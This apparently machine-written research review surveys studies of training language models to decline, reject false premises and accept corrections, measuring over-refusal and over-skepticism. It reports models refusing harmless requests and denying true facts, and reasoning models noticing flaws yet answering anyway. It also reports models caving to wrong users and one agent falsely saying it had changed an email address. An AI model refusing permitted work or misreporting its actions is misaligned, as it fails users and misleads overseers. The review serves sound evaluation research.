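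A penalty for needless refusals changes these incentives. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same kind of unanswerable mathematics, which made up about 30% of the problems. They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples from several subjects. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable problem, plus 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. The penalty for declining an answerable problem was up to 1, depending on the version. With the full penalty, a model that always declined would average at most −0.4.

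They tested the model on about 2,900 questions, drawn mostly from the benchmark AbstentionBench. The last column follows from the two refusal rates.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Accuracy on sound questions (%) | Declined sound questions (%) | Declined unanswerable questions (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable examples | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
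| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 1.3 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 1.1 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 1.3 |

The versions with no penalty and with the full penalty distinguished sound questions from unsound ones equally well. The penalty only raised the threshold for declining, which still matters because fewer sound questions are declined.

The final model answered 57.2% of the sound questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for the version trained without unanswerable examples. Its refusal rate on these questions was also about 20 points higher, so roughly half of the extra refusals seem to have replaced a right answer. Liang and colleagues say that the final model kept its performance on sound questions, since its accuracy rose from 48.8%, but the version trained without unanswerable examples is the fairer comparison.

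The ability to decline the right questions also turned out to be separate from the ability to explain what was missing from them. A version that skipped the preliminary fine-tuning declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions and 12.5% of sound ones, so it distinguished the two better (a *d′* of about 1.5). But it correctly explained what was missing for only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full method.

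This study also tested transfer to Abstain-QA, a benchmark not included in the training. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and refusals of sound ones from 15.3% to 16.8%. The model thus became slightly better at telling the two apart (*d′* rose from 0.5 to 0.7), but its accuracy on the sound questions rose by only 0.4 points. Before any of this training, the model already declined 82.3% of the factual questions that Shi and colleagues had used, so a high score on those doesn't require much skill.

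### The same dose in different models

The outcome depends on more than the share of unanswerable questions. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. They applied reinforcement learning to one copy directly and to another after fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of searches by a stronger model.

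When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the copy without fine-tuning declined 52.2% of the test questions. Its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 47.2% when all the training questions had answers. The fine-tuned copy declined only 1.8%, and its accuracy was about the same with unanswerable training questions as without them (55.7% vs. 54.4%). It probably declined so few because it never declined a test question before reinforcement learning, so there were few refusals to reward.

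Zhang and colleagues also tried a small fixed reward for declining any question. A reward of 0.05, compared with 1 for a right answer, made the copy without fine-tuning decline 99.9% of the questions. GRPO probably contributed to this because it scales rewards within each group of attempts at a question. If every other attempt in the group fails, a refusal worth 0.05 has as much effect on the update as one worth 1.

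Their own method makes the reward depend on the question. They first estimate *p*, the model's chance of answering that question correctly, and set

reward for declining = 1 − *p*^γ

They call γ the "courage" factor. At their preferred value of 0.2, the model receives a reward of about 0.13 for declining a question that it gets right half the time, and 0.45 for declining one that it gets right 5% of the time. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model declines more often than expected in a batch and raises it when the model declines less often.

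For the fine-tuned copy, this method raised refusals from 1.2% to 19.2% and lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%, so only about one in eight of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the share was more than one in four. The test questions came from standard sets with known answers, so the model was learning to predict its own failures rather than to find faults in the questions.

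### Teaching "I don't know" by imitation

Refusal-aware tuning uses supervised fine-tuning for the same goal. In its basic form, the model first answers every question in a training set. Questions it gets right keep their answers as targets, and for questions it gets wrong, the target becomes "I don't know". Here a question counts as sound if the model can answer it.

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that this tuning lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They identify two causes. Questions that the model represents almost identically can get opposite targets, because it answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. The model's knowledge also changes during training. Among questions where Llama-3-8B's chance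 of answering correctly started below one half, a trial round of fine-tuning raised that chance on 69%, yet the target for those questions would still have been "I don't know". Their method, CRaFT, filters out both kinds of example.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, choose examples by their gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. GRAIT keeps the unknown questions whose gradients are most similar to the average for learning to decline unknown questions. It then gives each one a weight:

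weight ∝ exp[*g* · (*G*ᵤ − *G*ₖ) / τ]

Here *g* is the example's gradient toward "I don't know", *G*ᵤ and *G*ₖ are the averages of that gradient over unknown and known questions, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. An example gets a high weight if training on it makes the model more likely to decline unknown questions but not known ones. Of the known questions, GRAIT keeps those the model answers most reliably. The final mix has four unknown questions for every known one.

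The table shows results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. R-Tuning is the basic method, and almost all answers that are neither right nor wrong are refusals.

| MMLU (%) | Llama 2 7B, right | Llama 2 7B, wrong | Llama 3 8B, right | Llama 3 8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 45.6 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| R-Tuning | 44.5 | 39.6 | 63.9 | 21.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.9 | 36.4 | 53.3 | 9.6 |
| GRAIT | 43.5 | 27.1 | 50.4 | 6.9 |

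GRAIT cut each model's wrong answers by about 26 points. Llama 2 also lost only 2 points of right answers, but Llama 3 lost more than 16. In all four tests, both models gave fewer right answers with GRAIT than with R-Tuning. But GRAIT removes many more wrong answers, so it limits over-refusal only relative to how often the model refuses to answer.

The weighting had a small effect, recovering 0.3 to 1.7 points of right answers while hardly changing the number of wrong ones. The choice of known questions mattered much more. Llama 3 got 61.4% right and 20.5% wrong when the known questions were chosen at random, and 64.0% right and 25.3% wrong when they were the ones it answered least reliably. These borderline examples kept the model answering but also stopped it from learning to decline much. The GRAIT paper concludes that over-refusal can't be eliminated. Examples that push a model to decline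 unknown questions tend to push it to decline known ones too, with a correlation of 0.89.

### One kind of refusal may not teach another

Models that read images often answer a question even when the image is blank or shows something other than what the question is about. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to reject false premises would also teach it to decline such questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, a dataset that teaches models to reject false claims about what a valid image contains. They then compared it with models trained on datasets they had made themselves. In this table, a failure means that the model answered as if an invalid image supported the question.

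| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Failures on invalid images (%) | Declined valid images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Valid images only | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| False premises about valid images | 73.9 | 1.4 |
| Unanswerable questions about valid images | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| Valid and blank images | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Valid and two kinds of wrong image | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1 | 22.2 |

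The model was worse after training on false premises than before, but training on valid images alone made it much worse still, so the false premises may not be the cause. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about images seems to make it answer regardless of the image, and the false-premise examples did not prevent this.

Training often transferred poorly even between kinds of invalid image. When the training set included blank images but no wrong ones, the model never failed on blank images but still failed on 91.6% of wrong ones. Training on wrong images from the same field as the question, such as a different chest X-ray, reduced failures on images from other fields to 5.0%. After training on wrong images from other fields, the model still failed on 47.8% of same-field images.

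The model trained on the most effective mixture declined more than a fifth of valid images. Its *d′*, which measures how well it distinguishes valid from invalid images, is about 2.3, nearly the same as the untrained model's. The comparison is rough because it pools different kinds of invalid image, and the model clearly improved on blank ones. Still, much of the overall gain seems to come from a lower threshold for declining.

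The threshold also varied by chance. Ahmed and colleagues added a preliminary stage that trains the model to match questions with the right images, and repeated the full method with different random seeds. Across four runs, the same Qwen model declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images, and it declined the most in the runs with the fewest failures. In two runs, another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 6.2% and 44.3%. Developers can adjust the threshold after training by making the model less likely to begin a refusal. In one Qwen run, this reduced needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with failures at 10.3%.

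The full method did carry over to new images. On the benchmark MMStar, failures fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right image stayed about the same (56.7% vs. 56.3%). Accuracy didn't change significantly on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether a model's answers depend on the image. The model learned when to decline, but these results don't show that it reasoned better about valid images.

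### Separating instructions from training

A prompt can also cause a model to refuse. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. They tested each model with and without an instruction to decline if the image didn't contain enough evidence, and with and without further training on 10,000 examples. One of the training methods, SimPO, learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

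| Declined unanswerable questions (%) | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor training | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.7 |
| Instruction only | 40.9 | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| SimPO only | 20.0 | 27.7 | 38.9 |
| SimPO and instruction | 48.2 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 87.7 | 90.3 | 94.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and instruction | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.9 |

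The evidence instruction alone added 27 to 39 points and supervised fine-tuning alone added 60 to 74, while SimPO added at most 7. An instruction to decline only harmful requests had much less effect, so the models were responding to the instruction's content and not just to the extra text. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen.

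More frequent refusals were not always clearer. After supervised fine-tuning, 18% to 31% of responses in one of the two prompt conditions mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer. For example, a response from the smallest model might say that the image lacked the necessary evidence and then give an answer anyway.

The test of sound inputs was also rather easy. Suresh and colleagues asked each model to explain what was in 176 images, and no version declined. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of images and knowledge didn't change detectably either. These results show that the models don't decline everything. However, open questions about details in a picture are much closer to the training data than requests for descriptions are, and the false-alarm rate on answerable questions of that kind is unknown.

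### Dose, balance and penalties

Sound examples are most useful when they differ from flawed ones only in the flaw. For *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated false-premise and true-premise questions from the same kind of image caption, changing only the premise, so a model couldn't tell them apart by topic. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Judging by their published figures, the model's hit rate rose from about 64% to 70%, while its false-alarm rate fell slightly, from about 12% to 11%. The gains are small, and the team tested them only on its own benchmark, without a comparison model trained on ordinary questions. But a change in how readily the model rejects premises can't explain both improvements, because it would have moved the two rates in the same direction.

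Balancing flawed and sound questions matters even when the model's weights don't change. Wang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. With the original instructions, the model corrected 29% of the flawed cancer questions and treated every sound one normally. Instructions optimized only on flawed questions raised the correction rate to 97%, but the model then treated just 25% of sound questions normally. With instructions optimized on both kinds, it corrected 50% of the flawed questions and treated 97% of the sound ones normally.

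The share of flawed examples in training and the penalty for false alarms mainly affect how readily a model declines to answer, and the right setting depends on how often users ask flawed questions. Suppose 13 of every 100 questions are flawed. At the rates Liang and colleagues measured, the version trained without a penalty would decline about 11 flawed questions and 31 sound ones. The penalty clearly helps, but the version trained with the full penalty would still decline about 18 sound questions along with 9 flawed ones, so two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes.

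## Over-skepticism in released models

Released models have usually gone through many kinds of training, some of which teach them to reject false premises, resist flattery or decline certain requests. So tests of these models can't isolate the effect of critique training, but they can show whether models reject true statements. Some do, occasionally to an absurd degree. In tests closer to ordinary use, though, models overlook flaws far more often than they object to sound material.

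### Denying a correct sum

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 5+8=13. The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

The model could evidently add the numbers, so something about the question must have triggered the denial. Murray and colleagues tested Haiku on dozens of wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same fault, but less consistently.

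Their explanation is that developers assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks, that each teach one behavior. If the questions in a chunk share some incidental feature, such as a turn of phrase, the model may learn to produce that chunk's behavior whenever that feature appears.

They built an automated search for such faults. It starts with a description of the fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features (for example, "the query is about cars"), and the model under test answers them. A third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault. The next round favors features from the highest-scoring prompts. At the end, the search returns its 75 best finds.

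| Share of the 75 selected prompts that showed the fault (%) | Unwarranted rebuttal | Refusal of a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 |

These percentages are better read as a measure of how easily the search could find a fault than as rates of error in ordinary use. With typical settings, 15 parallel searches each try 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, or up to about 100,000 prompts. A fault that affected only one prompt in a thousand could therefore fill all 75 places, even if the search picked its features at random. For Opus 4.5, the search found only about seven clear cases of unwarranted rebuttal.

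The comparison between models is also slightly uneven, because the features came from Tülu 3's own training questions, which may have made that model's faults easier to find.

Murray and colleagues took the top 45 bad prompts from each search, reworded each in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of these experiments, the fault still appeared in tens of percent of answers, only slightly less often than with the original wording. So a fault that is rare across all prompts can still be quite predictable for a user whose phrasing happens to trigger it.

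Most tests used a single question with no surrounding text. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models (standing instructions placed before the user's message) made the faults much less common but did not eliminate them. Tülu 3 also made fewer false denials when any exchange came before the question, even one in which the model had rejected a false claim. The results from these isolated questions therefore probably overstate the problem for people who use these models through an app or in a long conversation.

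### How a few hundred examples taught Tülu 3 to deny inventions

Tülu 3's developers released all of its training data, which includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach a model to push back against users and reject their premises. In about 250 of them, the user asks about an invention that never happened, and the model is trained to correct the mistake. For example, when asked when James Watt invented the airplane, it should answer that he did not invent it.

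The trained model also rejected true inventions. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not.

Murray and colleagues tested whether the 250 examples were responsible by training new models with different numbers of them and of added examples in which the model answered a question about a true invention. Removing examples about false inventions made the models deny true ones less often, as did adding examples about true inventions. In a second experiment, removing CoCoNot from the rest of the data lowered the general rate of rebuttal, so the rest of the data had also contributed to the problem.

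All of these models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time. They also rejected true ones less often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just less likely to object. This also suggests that the 250 examples had been adding little, since models with fewer of them still rejected nearly all the false inventions.

This is the clearest evidence from a released model's data that training in doubt can cause over-skepticism. It is also a case of a skill failing to transfer. From questions about false inventions, the model learned to answer a certain form of question with a denial, and it did so even for an invention it could have recognized as real. The experiments on balanced training also support adding true examples, but here those examples only had to match one narrow form of question.

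The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed in the full Tülu 3 recipe. Murray and colleagues tracked three other learned associations through those later stages, and some grew stronger while others weakened, in ways they could not predict. Larger models were also affected, with associations from the same data appearing in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

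### Rejecting valid causes

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) found a broader kind of over-skepticism, which he calls the Skepticism Trap. Five models read short scenarios and judged whether one thing had caused another. In the cases where the causal claim was invalid, something else explained the connection. For example, patients who receive a certain drug die more often, but only because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

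| Simplest level of the test (%) | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40 | 96 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims. Its *d′* was about 1.5 and its criterion about −1, so it had some ability to tell valid from invalid claims but was strongly biased toward rejecting them. On a test with only invalid claims, all five models would have scored between 96% and 100%, and the tendency to reject valid claims would have gone unnoticed.

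Chang reports only 50 valid claims per model, so the 95% interval for Haiku's acceptance rate is wide, from 26% to 55%. The paper's breakdown of the benchmark lists 50 cases at this level in total, which would include only 25 valid claims if half were valid. The scores fit 50 valid claims better, because a model can't accept exactly 90% of 25 claims.

Part of the disagreement may be about the meaning of "cause". In one scenario, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat, and the sulfur ignites. Haiku's answer was that striking the match did not cause it to light, because oxygen and the chemicals in the match head were also necessary. The answer got the events right but counted something as a cause only if it was sufficient on its own. That standard is still a fault, because it would rule out almost every everyday claim about causes, but it is a different fault from disbelieving the facts.

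Chang also tested how the model responds when a user says its answer may be wrong and asks it to think again. This test used 304 harder cases about whether a proposed intervention would work.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After "rethink" | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 64.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0 | 61.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 75.2 |
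| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6 | 20.7 | 5.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 20.7 |

Asking for a second analysis therefore lowered accuracy in four of the five models. GPT-5.2 lost three points even though it was five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A model that readily doubts claims may still give in when a user objects. Claude 3.5 Haiku was too skeptical of valid causes, yet it abandoned three quarters of its right answers as soon as a user questioned them.

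Chang's remedy uses a second model as a judge. The judge doesn't know the right answer and checks only whether the first model's verdict follows from that model's reasoning. If it doesn't, the first model gets a criticism and tries again. Chang reports improvement on a third set of questions, about what would have happened if events had gone differently, but gives no results for the simple causal claims. It therefore isn't clear that the method would make Haiku accept more of them.

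The third set also has inconsistent labels. In one example, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the correct response is that nobody can tell whether the light would have stayed off otherwise. In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and Chang counts the same response from GPT-5.2 as excessive hedging.

On a separate mathematics test, GPT-5.1 with the judge adopted none of users' wrong hints, compared with 8% to 11% under other methods. But it also rejected 12% of the right hints, while under the other methods it accepted them all. Accuracy still rose, because the model worked out the answer itself after rejecting a hint.

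### Missed flaws outnumber false alarms

Results are very different when the requests are more ordinary. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026; a different Chang) tested 11 models as shopping and entertainment assistants in *RPCBench*. Each model received a user's history, a list of items and a request. Some requests contained a flaw, such as a false claim about a book's publisher or a requirement that the listing couldn't confirm. The prompt didn't tell the models to look for flaws.

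The main control used 400 pairs of requests that were identical except that one in each pair contained a flaw. The models detected 2,176 of 4,400 flawed requests (49.45%) and objected to 24 of 4,400 sound ones (0.55%). Pooled across models, *d′* is about 2.5 and the criterion about +1.3, so the typical model distinguished flawed requests from sound ones fairly well but was very reluctant to object.

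If 13 of every 100 requests contain a flaw, roughly the share that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found in chatbot conversations, then at these rates a model would miss six or seven flaws in every 100 requests and object needlessly about once in every 200.

On the full benchmark of 4,623 requests, the models caught 77% of requirements that the data couldn't confirm and 63% of contradictions, but only 10% of cases where the user had left out something necessary. Some of those misses look reasonable. In one request, the user asks which of two weight benches can hold the user's weight plus the plates, but doesn't say how much that is. The listing gives a 600-pound limit for one bench and none for the other, so recommending the first is a minor mistake at most, though a careful assistant would mention that the user hadn't given the weight.

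A smaller test also found that missed flaws outnumbered false alarms. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise and needlessly declined one of 150 answerable questions. Chatbots that search the news also miss false premises. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of misleading questions and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. The chatbots tended to search for material that fitted the user's version of events instead of checking it.

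In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models programming tasks with missing or misleading information. Without being told to check for errors, the models reported between 12% and 57% of the flaws. When told to check, they reported between 46% and 81%. GPT-4.1 went from 23% to 81%, so it could find most of these flaws but seldom looked for them unprompted. Some of that rise may come from a greater readiness to object, as with the checklist that made some models distrust valid statistics.

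The rebuttals in *Chunky Post-Training* are compatible with these findings. Chen, Wu and Chang used plain requests that a model had no particular reason to suspect, while *Chunky Post-Training* searched for the wordings most likely to provoke a false denial. A model can have a false-alarm rate below 1% on plain requests and near 100% on a few of the wordings found by such a search.

### Reasoning models that notice a problem and answer anyway

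In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason at length made them worse at declining questions that have no answer. If such training made models more critical in general, they should have become better at this. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, some with missing details and some that nobody can answer yet. It also includes answerable questions.

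Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in two reasoning models, compared with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models had trained. In one test, letting a model reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or got worse.

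The models generally rarely abstained needlessly, so here too the bigger problem was answering when they shouldn't. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A small Llama model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a consistent drop.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention through Tülu 3's training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased it, although fine-tuning sharply reduced it for questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered abstention, which fits the earlier finding that training only on solvable problems makes a model stop answering "I don't know". Some of the initial rise may be less impressive than it looks, because AbstentionBench includes questions from CoCoNot, the collection used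 to train Tülu 3 to push back.

So Tülu 3 denies real inventions and also answers questions it should decline. The two faults involve different kinds of question, and a single skepticism score would hide both.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while they worked but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain when a problem is unsolvable. Across the seven models with visible reasoning that Chen, Wu and Chang tested, about 21% of all responses to flawed requests identified the flaw in the reasoning but left it out of the answer. For requests with missing information, the models left out nearly three quarters of the flaws they had noticed.

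Showing users all of those doubts would have produced more false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were mistaken. This was especially true of s1, a model whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself. It also expressed doubt about questions it could answer.

Long reasoning didn't reliably improve critique in RPCBench either. Within each model, detection rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell. The longest tenth of responses scored much worse than middle-length ones on a combined measure of detecting, locating and handling the flaw. Response length wasn't fixed, so hard requests may explain some of this decline by both lengthening responses and lowering scores. However, the decline among the longest responses remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of flaw and the length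 of the request.

### Accepting a true correction

A model also has to decide whether to believe a user who disagrees with it. In October 2026, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues tested this with seven models in *Correction or Manipulation?*. For each model, they chose some questions it consistently got right and others it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer, which was wrong for the first group and correct for the second. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a textbook, but never gave an argument.

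In this test, *d′* measures how much more readily the model gives way when the user is right.

| Model | Gave way to a user who was wrong (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53 to 81 | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 to 97 | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 to 100 | too near the ceiling to estimate |

The ranges cover different kinds of pressure. All the models except the two GPT-6 versions accepted at least 79% of true corrections, but mostly because they accepted nearly everything. The GPT-6 models were the best at telling true corrections from false ones, and their criterion was near zero or leaned toward rejecting them. At those values, they must have rejected roughly a fifth or more of the true corrections. This isn't necessarily over-skepticism, since the user gave no reasons and the model had consistently answered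 these questions wrong.

When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more willing to defer to them, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the titles could have used them to tell the two apart. More forceful wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to defer.

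Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When users claimed expertise, Llama's rate of giving in to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of true corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became more resistant to both kinds of user, without getting better at telling them apart. Only Llama improved at that, partly because it had started out agreeing with almost everyone. The instruction therefore had much the same weakness as training a model only to resist persuasion.

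In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly all of its right answers under pressure. Clear, checkable evidence seems to make it much easier for models to decide whether to go along with a user.

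Ministral 8B instead erred toward refusal. With verified users, it refused in 50.4% of conversations and falsely said it had made the change in another 20.0%. It acted without verification only 1.3% of the time.

### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers publish some evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

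Cybersecurity is harder, because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone defending a system. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. Without the exact rates, we can't tell whether Sonnet 5 is better at distinguishing the two or just more likely to refuse either.

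Some refusals come from separate classifiers that can block a request, not from the model itself. Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1's classifiers. They block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. A user who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier produced it.

These results are about models declining requests. Much of the public evidence that recent models disbelieve true statements is anecdotal. In November 2025, users reported that Google's Gemini 3 disputed the current date. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small company's news screening dismissed a real Anthropic announcement as probably fabricated, until someone opened the original page.

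Such stories don't show how often the problem occurs, but the likely cause is that a model's training data ends at some date, so a true report of a later event can look as unfamiliar as an invented one. Training models to rely on their memory over a document could make this worse for recent news, where the document is usually more accurate. Looking up the source works more reliably than a general instruction to be more or less skeptical.

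### Tracing a behavior to its training

Chang blames the Skepticism Trap on safety training that rewards refusal, but acknowledges that he can't attribute it to particular training data without access to the models' weights and training records. He compares products from different companies, which differ in almost every way. Kirichenko and colleagues made a better comparison, because each of their reasoning models shared a starting point with its counterpart. But the reasoning training changed the questions, target answers and text length all at once.

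Access to the training data helps in finding the cause of such behavior but may not be enough. The 250 false inventions were about 0.03% of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples, and nobody would expect so few to matter. In another case, Tülu 3 refused various harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Using a keyword search, Murray and colleagues traced the refusals to several training examples that declined to give technical details of that phone.

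Most faults don't involve such a distinctive word, so they built a second tool. It takes a faulty answer, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data, and counts which features the corresponding questions share. The result suggests which training examples caused the fault, but only retraining without them can confirm it. Later training stages can strengthen or weaken a habit, which makes its link to those examples harder to see. The system prompts that developers add to their products also obscure the link.

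Haiku 4.5's denial of correct sums looks a lot like Tülu 3's denial of true claims about inventions, since the wording of the question triggers both. An obvious possible cause is a set of training examples in which the model corrects false arithmetic. But Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's training data, and only Anthropic could retrain the model without any such examples to see whether the denials stop.
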